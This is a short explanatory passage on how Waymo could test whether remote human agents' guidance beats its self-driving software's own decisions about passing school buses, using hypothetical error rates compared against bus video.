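To find out whether an agent's answer helps, Waymo could record what its software would have done without it, then check both choices against video of the bus. If agents wrongly sent cars past a bus in 5 of 10,000 cases, and the software alone would have done so in 20, Waymo should keep using agents for these decisions. If the figures were reversed, it should let the software decide. The January incident could have happened in either case, so it doesn't show which is better.
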